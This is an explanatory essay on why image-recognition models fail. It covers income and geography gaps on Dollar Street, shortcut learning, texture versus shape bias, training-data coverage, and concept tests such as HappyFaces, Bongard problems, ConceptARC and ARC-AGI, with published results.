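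An answer counted as right if any of a system's first five labels matched the object's name in Dollar Street. Human annotators, who could see the photograph, judged the matches, so synonyms weren't a problem. The annotators all lived in the United States and might not have recognised every object, but DeVries and colleagues thought this had very little effect on the results.

Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for photographs from homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those from homes with incomes above $3,500, with incomes adjusted for local prices. All six systems showed this pattern. The gap between countries was wider, with accuracy about 15 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. These estimates are less precise than the number of photographs suggests, because the photographs are clustered by home. Each income group has about 2,370 photographs,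 but they would come from only about 30 homes if each home contributed equally.

For soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, all six systems gave "food" as their first label. Microsoft's service also returned "cheese" and "bread", and Google's returned "spam". For soap beside a sink in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, IBM's service returned "soap dispenser", but Microsoft's returned "toilet", "design", "art" and "sink". A higher income therefore didn't guarantee a correct label, although the soap in richer homes was at least in a typical place or a familiar bottle.

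Income and geography overlap, since most of the poorest homes are in poor countries. To separate them, DeVries and colleagues looked at only the 2,221 photographs from India. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so country can't be the only cause.

DeVries and colleagues also examined where the photographs in three well-known training collections, ImageNet, COCO and OpenImages, came from. All three had far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia in proportion to population. One reason may be that the makers of such collections usually search the web for pictures tagged with English words. When the researchers searched Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and then in Hindi, the pictures looked clearly different. This imbalance explains the gap in the commercial services only if the companies' own training images, which are secret, are similarly unbalanced.

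In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark how each Dollar Street object differed from typical examples, for instance in colour, shape or background. For the research models in the study, the gaps were mostly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and darker lighting. The last two would also make a familiar object such as a dining chair harder to recognise. The link is a correlation, but it suggests that part of the gap comes from the conditions in which people took the photographs rather than from unfamiliar kinds of object.

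### Does a straw mat count as a bed?

Some of the errors may come from the dataset's labels. In certain categories, Dollar Street labels objects by how the family uses them. DeVries and colleagues point out that some of its "refrigerators" in poorer homes are pots and pans that keep things cool. A service that correctly identifies one of these as a "pot" is still marked wrong.

A straw mat that a family sleeps on raises the same difficulty. If a bed is a piece of furniture with a frame or a mattress, "mat" is the right answer. If a bed is whatever people regularly sleep on, the mat is a bed, and a service that returns only "mat" has missed its main use. A furniture shop would want the first definition, while a charity checking whether families had somewhere to sleep would want the second.

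The second definition also depends on information that the image may not contain. The photographer was in the house and could learn where the family slept. By day the same mat might be used for sitting or drying grain and look no different. People who had only the photograph might also fail to answer "bed", and that wouldn't mean they lacked the concept.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) reorganises Dollar Street by what objects are for and tests CLIP, a research model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. When labels named functions instead of objects, the gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points. This supports the idea that the choice of categories produces part of the gap. It doesn't prove that CLIP understands what a mat is for, since a broader label is easier to match, just as "mammal" is easier than "cat".

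Differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole gap in the commercial services' accuracy. If all 117 categories were the same size, and a service was always right about a disputed category in the richest homes and always wrong in the poorest, five disputed categories would lower average accuracy in the poorest homes by 5/117, or about 4 points. It would take twelve to produce the full 10-point gap, and the paper mentions only a few. Soap isn't one of them, because Nepalese soap is soap under any definition, so labelling it "cheese" is an error.

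Scoring the same answers against both keys would separate the two kinds of error. For the mat, "mat" would be right by form and "bed" by function, while "food" would be wrong by both. DeVries and colleagues didn't report their results this way, and nobody appears to have repeated their test on the current versions of these services.

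## Why do image classifiers make these errors?

Researchers explain these errors in two main ways. The first is that training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label, so a model can learn to label an image "sheep" because it contains grass. The second is that the training images included too few examples like the one the model got wrong. Either could explain why a model fails to recognise a sheep in a kitchen, because such photographs are rare and contain no grass. But the two explanations imply different remedies, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

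### 10,000 photographs, 1,000 with sheep

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 photographs (all the numbers in this example are invented). Sheep appear in 1,000 of them, and 900 of those also show grass. Of the 9,000 photographs without sheep, another 900 show grass. So 1,800 photographs show grass and 8,200 don't, which gives

P(sheep | grass) = 900/1,800 = 50%

P(sheep | no grass) = 100/8,200 ≈ 1.2%

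Training favours a model that learns to associate sheep with grass. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a model that gave every photograph a "sheep" score of 0.1 would have an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that could detect only grass would average about 0.18, even though grass is not part of a sheep.

Now suppose the model also detects a vague woolly outline, which is three times as likely in a photograph with a sheep as in one without, whether or not there is grass. Under Bayes' rule, the outline multiplies the odds of a sheep by three. On grass, the odds go from 900:900 to 2,700:900, a probability of 75%. Indoors, they go from 100:8,100 to 300:8,100, or about 3.6%.

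The same outline therefore scores 75% in a field and 3.6% in a kitchen, and a service with a minimum confidence of 50% would return "sheep" only for the field. The kitchen score would reach 50% only if the evidence from the animal were 81 times as likely with a sheep as without. A sharp view of a sheep's face might be strong enough evidence, so the background should matter most when the animal is small, blurred or half hidden.

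For photographs like the original 10,000, these scores are correct. They become wrong when the frequencies change, for example when a customer photographs sheep in barns. A model like this would tend to report sheep in empty fields and miss sheep indoors, the two mistakes that Janelle Shane collected.

### The easiest rule that works

Grass is a spurious cue here, and a rule that relies on it is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. Standard tests don't reveal shortcuts because researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test images. If 90% of the sheep in the training images are on grass, about 90% of the sheep in the test images will be too.

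Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position. It did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when the layout changed. People would assume that shape was the intended rule, but nothing in the training images indicated this.

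A network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, could not have learned this shortcut. The loss function matters too, because the usual one encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

Shortcuts can also be hard to spot. One model detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. The paper collects similar examples from many fields. They are good evidence that shortcuts are widespread, but the paper doesn't measure what share of a model's errors they cause.

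### A cat with an elephant's skin

Like backgrounds, an object's surface often predicts its label, so a model could use the surface as a shortcut and ignore the shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using cue-conflict images, in which software gives one object the surface of another. In their best-known example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat", but labelled it "Indian elephant" after the cat was given an elephant's skin.

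The full test had 1,280 images in 16 categories. The researchers built them only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Volunteers looked at each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

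This measure ignores answers that match neither shape nor texture. A network that named the shape in 8 of 100 images and the texture in 28 would score 22%, even though its answers matched neither on the other 64. The researchers acknowledge that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't seem to require much knowledge of shape. BagNets are networks that use only small patches of an image and ignore how the patches fit together. A BagNet using patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70% of photographs. A new BagNet, trained and tested on the same photographs after each was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, did so for only 10%.

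A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape share of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs. So the same type of network could learn to use shape when texture no longer predicted the label. However, the network trained on repainted photographs was less accurate on ordinary ones, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6% compared with 92.9%.

Reliance on texture would also explain why Watson called UnifyID's cubist cats "crazy quilt".

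### The scrambled camel

Shape can mean the overall arrangement of an object's parts or the small details of its edges. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated the two using black silhouettes of six objects, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for all six.

The researchers first cut up six silhouettes and rearranged the parts, which kept most of the edges but destroyed the overall shape. VGG-19 still ranked the right label in its top five for five of them. People given one second to look named only 28% of the scrambled objects correctly. The researchers then restored the arrangement but gave the silhouettes jagged edges. People named 92% of these correctly, but VGG-19 got none of the six right. Its answers included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, presumably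 because a jagged outline resembles curly fur.

It is debatable whether the network's answer for a scrambled camel counts as a success. The volunteers who recognised some of the parts also said the scrambled objects weren't real examples of their categories, much as four chair legs are not a chair.

The other experiments used images similar to the ice chair and the chair drawn in three lines. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on 20 photographs of glass figurines and 40 outline drawings. Neither network's top answer was correct for any of them. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". It did better with 40 black silhouettes, placing the right label in its top five for 20 of them. That number fell to 9 when the silhouettes were red and 7 when they were white on black. Even its successes therefore depended partly on surface colour, whereas people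 recognise silhouettes of any colour.

The evidence on texture is weaker. Baker and colleagues gave 40 silhouettes the surfaces of other objects, for example by putting a golf ball's dimples on a teapot. VGG-19's top answer matched the shape for 5 images, the texture for 4 and neither for 31. It gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper by the same team, summarises this as showing that the networks classify by texture, which is a stronger claim than the original result supports.

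These results come from small sets of pictures and old networks. Six silhouettes are too few to estimate how often VGG-19 still recognises silhouettes after they are scrambled, although the difference between its performance and people's is large.

### Is it really texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict test. First, the textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. The "bottle" texture, for example, was a picture of many bottles. Second, the software spread the texture over the background, so it filled more of the image than the object did. Third, the volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) likewise shows examples in which the method separates shape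 and texture poorly.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs, rather than putting different kinds in conflict. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to break up local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

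| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from smoothing, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training made that drop much smaller. CLIP, the research model that matches images with text, came closest to people.

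The comparison is uneven, though. By the paper's measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The networks may have lost less accuracy from smoothing partly because smoothing removed less information. The paper acknowledges that its methods reduce features without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds block-like edges.

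The 27.6% is still hard to explain if the network relies on texture alone. Each tile was about 37 pixels wide and kept its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm beyond the effect of the new edges.

Much of the disagreement is about where to draw the line between texture and shape. A short stretch of curved edge counts as local shape for Burgert and Baker, but it can be part of the "texture" in a cue-conflict image or in a BagNet's patch. All three teams have evidence that older networks relied heavily on small details and relied much less than people do on how those details fit together. I think this narrower conclusion is safer than "neural networks see texture", but it shouldn't be applied to newer models without testing them.

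### How many wormsnakes were in the training images?

The rival explanation is based on the number of training examples of each concept. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five public training collections, the largest of which has about 400 million images. They counted a photograph only if its caption mentioned the concept and tagging software also found the concept in the picture. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

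For the CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images)

Every tenfold increase in the number of pictures of a concept therefore adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures added 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 9,000 pictures. This is a serious problem for rare concepts, and over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections.

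Udandarao and colleagues also collected 130,000 new test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was smaller for the more capable models.

Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A tropical kingbird looks like several other birds, and many people couldn't name it either. The researchers checked a different explanation, that common concepts do well only because the training images include near-copies of the test images. The trend remained after they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

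Frequency also seems to matter less in some settings. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that models trained on at least 400 million images handled uneven frequencies well on most test collections. The exceptions were mainly specialised collections, such as those of bird species, flowers and satellite pictures.

### Sketches that resemble the training sketches

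Coverage also depends on how closely the training images resemble the test images, because a count of sheep images doesn't distinguish photographs from drawings. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured this resemblance for ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches of ImageNet's classes. They scored each sketch's similarity to its closest training image, with 1 meaning practically identical. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of sketches whose closest match scored 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate in the training images.

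That is a correlation, so the researchers also retrained CLIP. They started with about 201 million images, including ImageNet's own training photographs, and removed the 8.3 million (about 4%) that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet photograph did. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. On ObjectNet, the photographs of household objects in random rooms and rotations, removing close matches lowered accuracy only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

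However, the retrained model still had plenty of sketches to learn from. The procedure might remove a sketch of a dog that closely resembled one in the test, but it left less similar sketches of dogs and sketches of other things. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter experiment, in which CLIP was trained on natural images with drawings, paintings and other renditions filtered out. This model was consistently and significantly less accurate on renditions than one trained on an equally large collection that included them.

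Together, these experiments suggest that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on a near-copy, but that training on sketches of some kind helps a lot. Other line drawings in the training images might therefore help it recognise the chair drawn in three lines, even if none of them showed that chair.

### More photographs, or different ones?

The two explanations lead to different predictions about larger training collections. If the company in the sheep example collects 100,000 photographs in the same proportions, a photograph with grass will still have a 50% chance of containing a sheep, and one without grass a 1.2% chance, so the shortcut will be as useful as before. Under the coverage explanation, accuracy should improve, though slowly, because the collection now includes 1,000 sheep without grass instead of 100.

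Suppose instead that the company still has 10,000 photographs and 1,000 sheep, but only 100 of the sheep are on grass. The chance of a sheep is then 10% with or without grass, so grass does not help predict one. With the woolly outline, the score for the indoor sheep is now 25%, up from 3.6%, and the score for the sheep in the field is also 25%, down from 75%. An explanation based only on the number of sheep would predict no change, because that number is the same.

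The closest real experiment used repainted ImageNet photographs. The researchers kept the objects but changed their surfaces, and the network's shape share rose by 59 percentage points. The number of examples per class can't explain that rise. Similarity between the training and test images might explain some of it, because the cue-conflict images used for testing were also artificially restyled. To reduce this problem, the researchers restyled the training images with a different method.

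Other evidence favours gaps in training coverage as the explanation. Models do badly on rare concepts even when nothing in the picture is obviously misleading, and shortcuts don't explain why accuracy rises so steadily with the number of examples. Alcorn and colleagues' school-bus results also support the coverage explanation, since training on unusual views of one bus did little to improve recognition of another.

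Studies disagree about whether scaling up a model stops it from relying on spurious cues. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at separating true examples of a class from misleading ones. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier research in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds. But *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that background errors persist in large CLIP models and concludes that scaling alone won't fix them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that simply adding data rarely removes shortcuts.

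These findings can all be true, since an error can become less common without disappearing. Comparisons of model size also don't directly test the prediction about data, because a model can be larger without having a larger or more varied training collection. Real networks also differ from the one in the sheep example, where the outline stayed equally vague however many photographs there were. A real network trained on more photographs of sheep may detect the animal better and so rely less on the grass, even if grass predicts sheep as well as before.

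The variety of the training data probably matters more than its size alone. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP models held up well when backgrounds varied, and suggests that their training images already included many such variations. It also found that models trained on the public LAION collection coped better with unusual shapes, while those trained on another collection, WIT, coped better with unusual backgrounds and poses.

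### From open models to commercial services

All of these experiments used research models. Companies keep their services' training images secret, so researchers have to infer the causes of the services' errors from models they can inspect.

Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies were strongly correlated across four public collections (coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97), although the collections differed greatly in size and in how their makers had filtered them. A company that gathers images from the web would probably end up with similar gaps. CLIP models trained on private collections from OpenAI and Google also did worse on the rare concepts. But a company may also buy photographs, pay people to label them, or add examples where customers complain, and any of these could change which errors remain.

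It is usually impossible to tell what caused a single error. When six systems labelled Nepalese soap "food", they may have been trained on too few images of such soap, or the surroundings may have suggested a kitchen. A tester could photograph the same soap beside a British sink. If the label changed to "soap", the tester would know that the surroundings had contributed to the error, but not how many images of such soap were in the training data.

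## How do tests check for a concept rather than a cue that usually accompanies it?

An ordinary test doesn't show whether a model recognises sheep or the grass around them. Researchers have tried to solve this by separating the concept from its usual cue in the test images, asking about relations that can't be inferred from any single object, and testing one concept in many different forms. Most of these tests use captioned faces, squiggles or coloured grids instead of ordinary photographs. This removes some unwanted cues but also makes the tests less like what image-recognition services do.

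### A smiling face marked "SAD"

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, released an image collection called HappyFaces in 2022. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, "HAPPY" always appears on smiling faces and "SAD" on unsmiling ones. A program trained on these images can learn to recognise the expression or to read the word, and either rule classifies all of them correctly. The images used for scoring contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so the two rules give different answers on half of them.

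The program has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, so it doesn't have to identify which rule its makers wanted. To help with this, the benchmark supplies additional unlabelled images, and in some of them the face and the word conflict. Aligned AI calls the share of conflicting images the mix rate. A low mix rate makes the task harder because the program has fewer examples in which the two features conflict.

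The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers. A program that learned only to read the word, and used that rule for both classifiers, would be right about every word and half the expressions, scoring 75%, so only higher scores are good evidence that a program has also learned to recognise the expression. The best result Aligned AI reported was 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, presumably with one of its own then-unpublished methods. An earlier method, DivDis, tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%, where the word and the expression are unrelated.

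HappyFaces is a small version of a more general problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses its title term for safely extending a concept from the narrow setting where it was defined to a wider one. One example is death, which doctors could once define as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain followed. Heart transplants broke that link, and the definition moved to the brain. A program trained on earlier deaths could not have determined which of these features mattered.

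### How many rules fit the labelled images?

The same difficulty applies to the faces. A program that calls a smiling face marked "SAD" sad hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since it may have learned to read, and reading is one of three rules that fit the labelled images perfectly.

| Rule for "happy" | Smiling, marked "SAD" | Unsmiling, marked "HAPPY" |
|---|---|---|
| The face smiles | Happy | Sad |
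| The word is "HAPPY" | Sad | Happy |
| Both are true | Sad | Sad |
| At least one is true | Happy | Happy |

HappyFaces accepts only the first two of these rules. If k yes-or-no features always agree in training, the training labels cover only 2 of the 2ᵏ possible combinations. Each of the other 2ᵏ − 2 combinations could be labelled either way, so 2^(2ᵏ − 2) rules fit the training data. That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and 16,384 for four.

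Real images have far more than four features. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI describes pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. The label is "zero" if both digits are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper-left curve of either zero would also distinguish the labels, as would hundreds of other fragments. Armstrong accepts that people decide which features count, but he thinks the unlabelled images narrow the choice. If they include a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

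The objection is valid against any test that trains a program only on matching images and then marks it wrong on conflicting ones. HappyFaces mostly avoids it, because the program can keep both interpretations and let a person choose the intended one.

Varying the training data can also stop a program from relying on the cue. Programs that learn the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level tend to run to the right and ignore the coin if someone moves it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that even mild variation in the coin's position during training fixes this, and it treats reliance on spurious cues in image classification as the same kind of failure.

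A program could pass HappyFaces without any concept of happiness. It could sort the unlabelled images into four groups by appearance, use the labelled images to identify two of the groups, and then attach the other two groups to these in each possible way. The same procedure would work on red and blue squares with stripes or dots. Passing shows that a program can separate two features, which is useful, but a concept of happiness involves more than that.

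Success with one pair of features is also weak evidence of success with others. In Waterbirds, a popular test of the same type, the background usually matches the kind of bird, and researchers look at accuracy on the combination of bird and background where a model does worst, such as a waterbird on land. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares published results for methods meant to reduce reliance on such cues. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on another image collection, NICO++.

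### Two squiggles, same or different

A relation such as "same" depends on both objects. Suppose each picture shows two squiggles, identical in half the pictures and different in the rest. If software draws new squiggles for every picture, looking at one of them leaves the chance of "same" at 50%, so a model has to compare the two. The squiggles have to be new because ten fixed shapes would form only 55 pairs, 10 identical and 45 different, and a network could memorise them all.

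*Comparing Machines and Humans on a Visual Categorization Test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes 23 problems made from random closed outlines. Some depend on whether the outlines are identical, and others on how they are arranged, for example whether one is inside another. People usually found the rule after a few examples, while the learning programs of the time made more errors even after thousands.

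In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained convolutional networks on problems about sameness and problems about position. The networks had much more difficulty with sameness. Puebla and Bowers (2022) tested newer networks in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Support Relational Reasoning in the Same-Different Task?* Those networks did well on new pictures in the style they had been trained on, but much worse when the shapes were drawn in certain other styles.

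That last result is the most informative of the three because identical shapes match whether they are drawn as thin outlines or solid blocks. A network that fails after a change of style has therefore learned something narrower than sameness. All three studies tested research programs rather than today's multimodal models.

### Large on the left, small on the right

Bongard problems, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, each have six pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver must find a rule that is true of all the pictures on one side and none on the other, without being told which relation to look for.

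In an invented example on one of Bongard's themes, the left-hand pictures show a big circle, a big solid triangle, a big star and three other big shapes. The right-hand ones show a small circle, a small solid triangle, a small star and three other small shapes. The rule can't be "round" or "solid", because each side has a circle and a solid triangle. Only size separates the two sides, so the answer is "large on the left, small on the right". A single picture wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because the circle is large only compared with the shapes on the other side.

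*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies from 2024 and 2025 that gave such problems to multimodal models. The models did poorly, apparently because they had more trouble seeing the pictures than reasoning about them. A tester can check this by describing the twelve pictures to the model in words. If the model then finds the rule, its difficulty was with the images. Successes also need checking, because the classic problems and their solutions have long been online and the model may have seen them in training.

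One way to test for a concept is to change a familiar puzzle slightly. GPT-3 matched people on analogies between strings of letters, but later studies, which Beger and colleagues also review, found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that did not affect people's performance.

### Sixteen concepts, thirty grids each

The third kind of test introduces such variation systematically. It grew out of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The tasks need no knowledge beyond basic ideas about objects, small numbers and geometry.

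Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, point out that solving one task about counting doesn't show that a program can count, because it may have reached the answer another way. They therefore chose 16 concepts and made ten tasks for each, with three test grids per task. In one task on sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they aren't. These tasks look so different that a cue that works for one is unlikely to work for the others.

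Moskvichev and colleagues compared 415 people with GPT-4 and with the two best programs from a 2020 ARC contest. Each person and program had three guesses per grid. The table gives the percentage solved for some of the concepts, and the last row gives the average across all 16.

| Concept | People | Winning contest program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up | 97 | 50 | 20 |
| Centre | 94 | 50 | 33 |
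| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 |
| Same and different | 88 | 53 | 17 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 13 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 3 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 |
| All 16 | 91 | 51 | 19 |

GPT-4 scored below 30% on all of the 16 concepts except "centre". The comparison with people is somewhat uneven, because people saw coloured pictures and GPT-4 got a text version. The researchers also removed 67 participants who failed very simple tasks or gave nonsensical explanations. This was reasonable, since participants could finish the study fastest by pretending to fail, but it means the 91% applies only to people who were trying.

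The contest program's 51% score is a good reason not to equate accuracy with having a concept. The program searched for a sequence of grid operations that turned each "before" into its "after". The programmer wrote all 142 operations by hand and supplied any ideas about objects or boundaries.

### The right grid for an unintended reason

By 2025 the best models were as accurate as people, at least when the tasks were presented as text. Beger and colleagues gave the 480 grids to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt each. They presented every task as rows of numbers, with a digit for each colour, and again as an image. The table shows the percentage of correct grids at medium reasoning effort, with and without permission to write and run Python code.

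| Model | Text | Text, with Python | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People, who saw images, got 73.0% right on their first attempt. (The 91% in the 2023 study allowed three.)

Each model also had to state its rule, and Beger and colleagues judged whether it was the one the designers intended. In one task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to list the rarest numbers in order and take the second smallest, which happened to produce the right answer.

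When the models could use Python in the text version, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude. The figure for people was 7%, but it is uncertain because about another 19% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If only correct grids with an intended rule counted, o3 would score at most 55% and people between 54% and 68%. People probably relied on the intended concepts more often, but the size of their lead depends on the unclassified rules.

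The unintended rules may not be mistakes. A few demonstrations fit many rules, as the labelled faces did, and Beger and colleagues don't call these rules incorrect. People also couldn't have sorted the colours by number, because they never saw the numbers, and nobody has tested what they would do with the text version. Even so, someone who infers from a correct grid that o3 understands "top and bottom" would sometimes be wrong.

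With images, the models were better at stating the rule than at producing the grid. o3 gave an intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but a correct grid for only 29.2%. The gap was wider for Gemini, at 23.5% against 5.8%. Beger and colleagues noticed that the models often misjudged the size of the grid, and a model that counts nine columns where there are ten will get the answer wrong even if its rule is right. Python probably helped o3 by letting it read the grid with image-processing software.

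A stated rule may not be how the model solved the task, although the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases that the team checked. When the team repeated 48 of the tasks three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only 54 to 56% of cases, so Claude's odd rule for the middle colour is better treated as a single answer than as a consistent pattern.

### Ten grids for every rule

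ConceptARC's tasks have been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates new tasks and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. The researchers presented the tasks as text to eight models whose weights are public.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%) but badly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). People in the 2023 study also found "order" the hardest of the 16 concepts, so part of this pattern may come from the tasks.

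Qwen solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23%. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that models don't apply their rules consistently. But even occasional slips greatly reduce the share of tasks solved completely. A solver who had the right rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would complete all ten only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If Qwen's successes were instead spread at random over all the grids, it would complete about 1% of the tasks. The 23% suggests that it had a reliable rule for some tasks and a partial rule, or frequent slips, on many others.

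Qwen's internal representations of two tasks tended to be similar if both required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. Sharing a concept, such as "inside and outside", was less closely linked to similarity. This is only a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and it doesn't show that the model uses these representations to find its answers.

### ARC-AGI scores up to September 2026

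ARC now has three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and AI companies routinely quote their scores on them. In the first two, the solver completes grids. The third consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by trying things.

In late 2024, an early version of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on 100 unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Beger and colleagues later ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public tasks, at medium effort. It scored 77.2% and 80.8% on ARC-AGI-1, and 22.5% and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025, and newer models have very probably scored higher.

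The ARC-AGI-3 scores are more recent. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, both on games that aren't fully public. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says people can solve all of the games. Other companies have released models since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so Astra's scores may no longer be the highest.

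The two scores differ mainly because of the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, Astra keeps only the notes it writes during a game. In the other set-up, the software also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows how much this changed the scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
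| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

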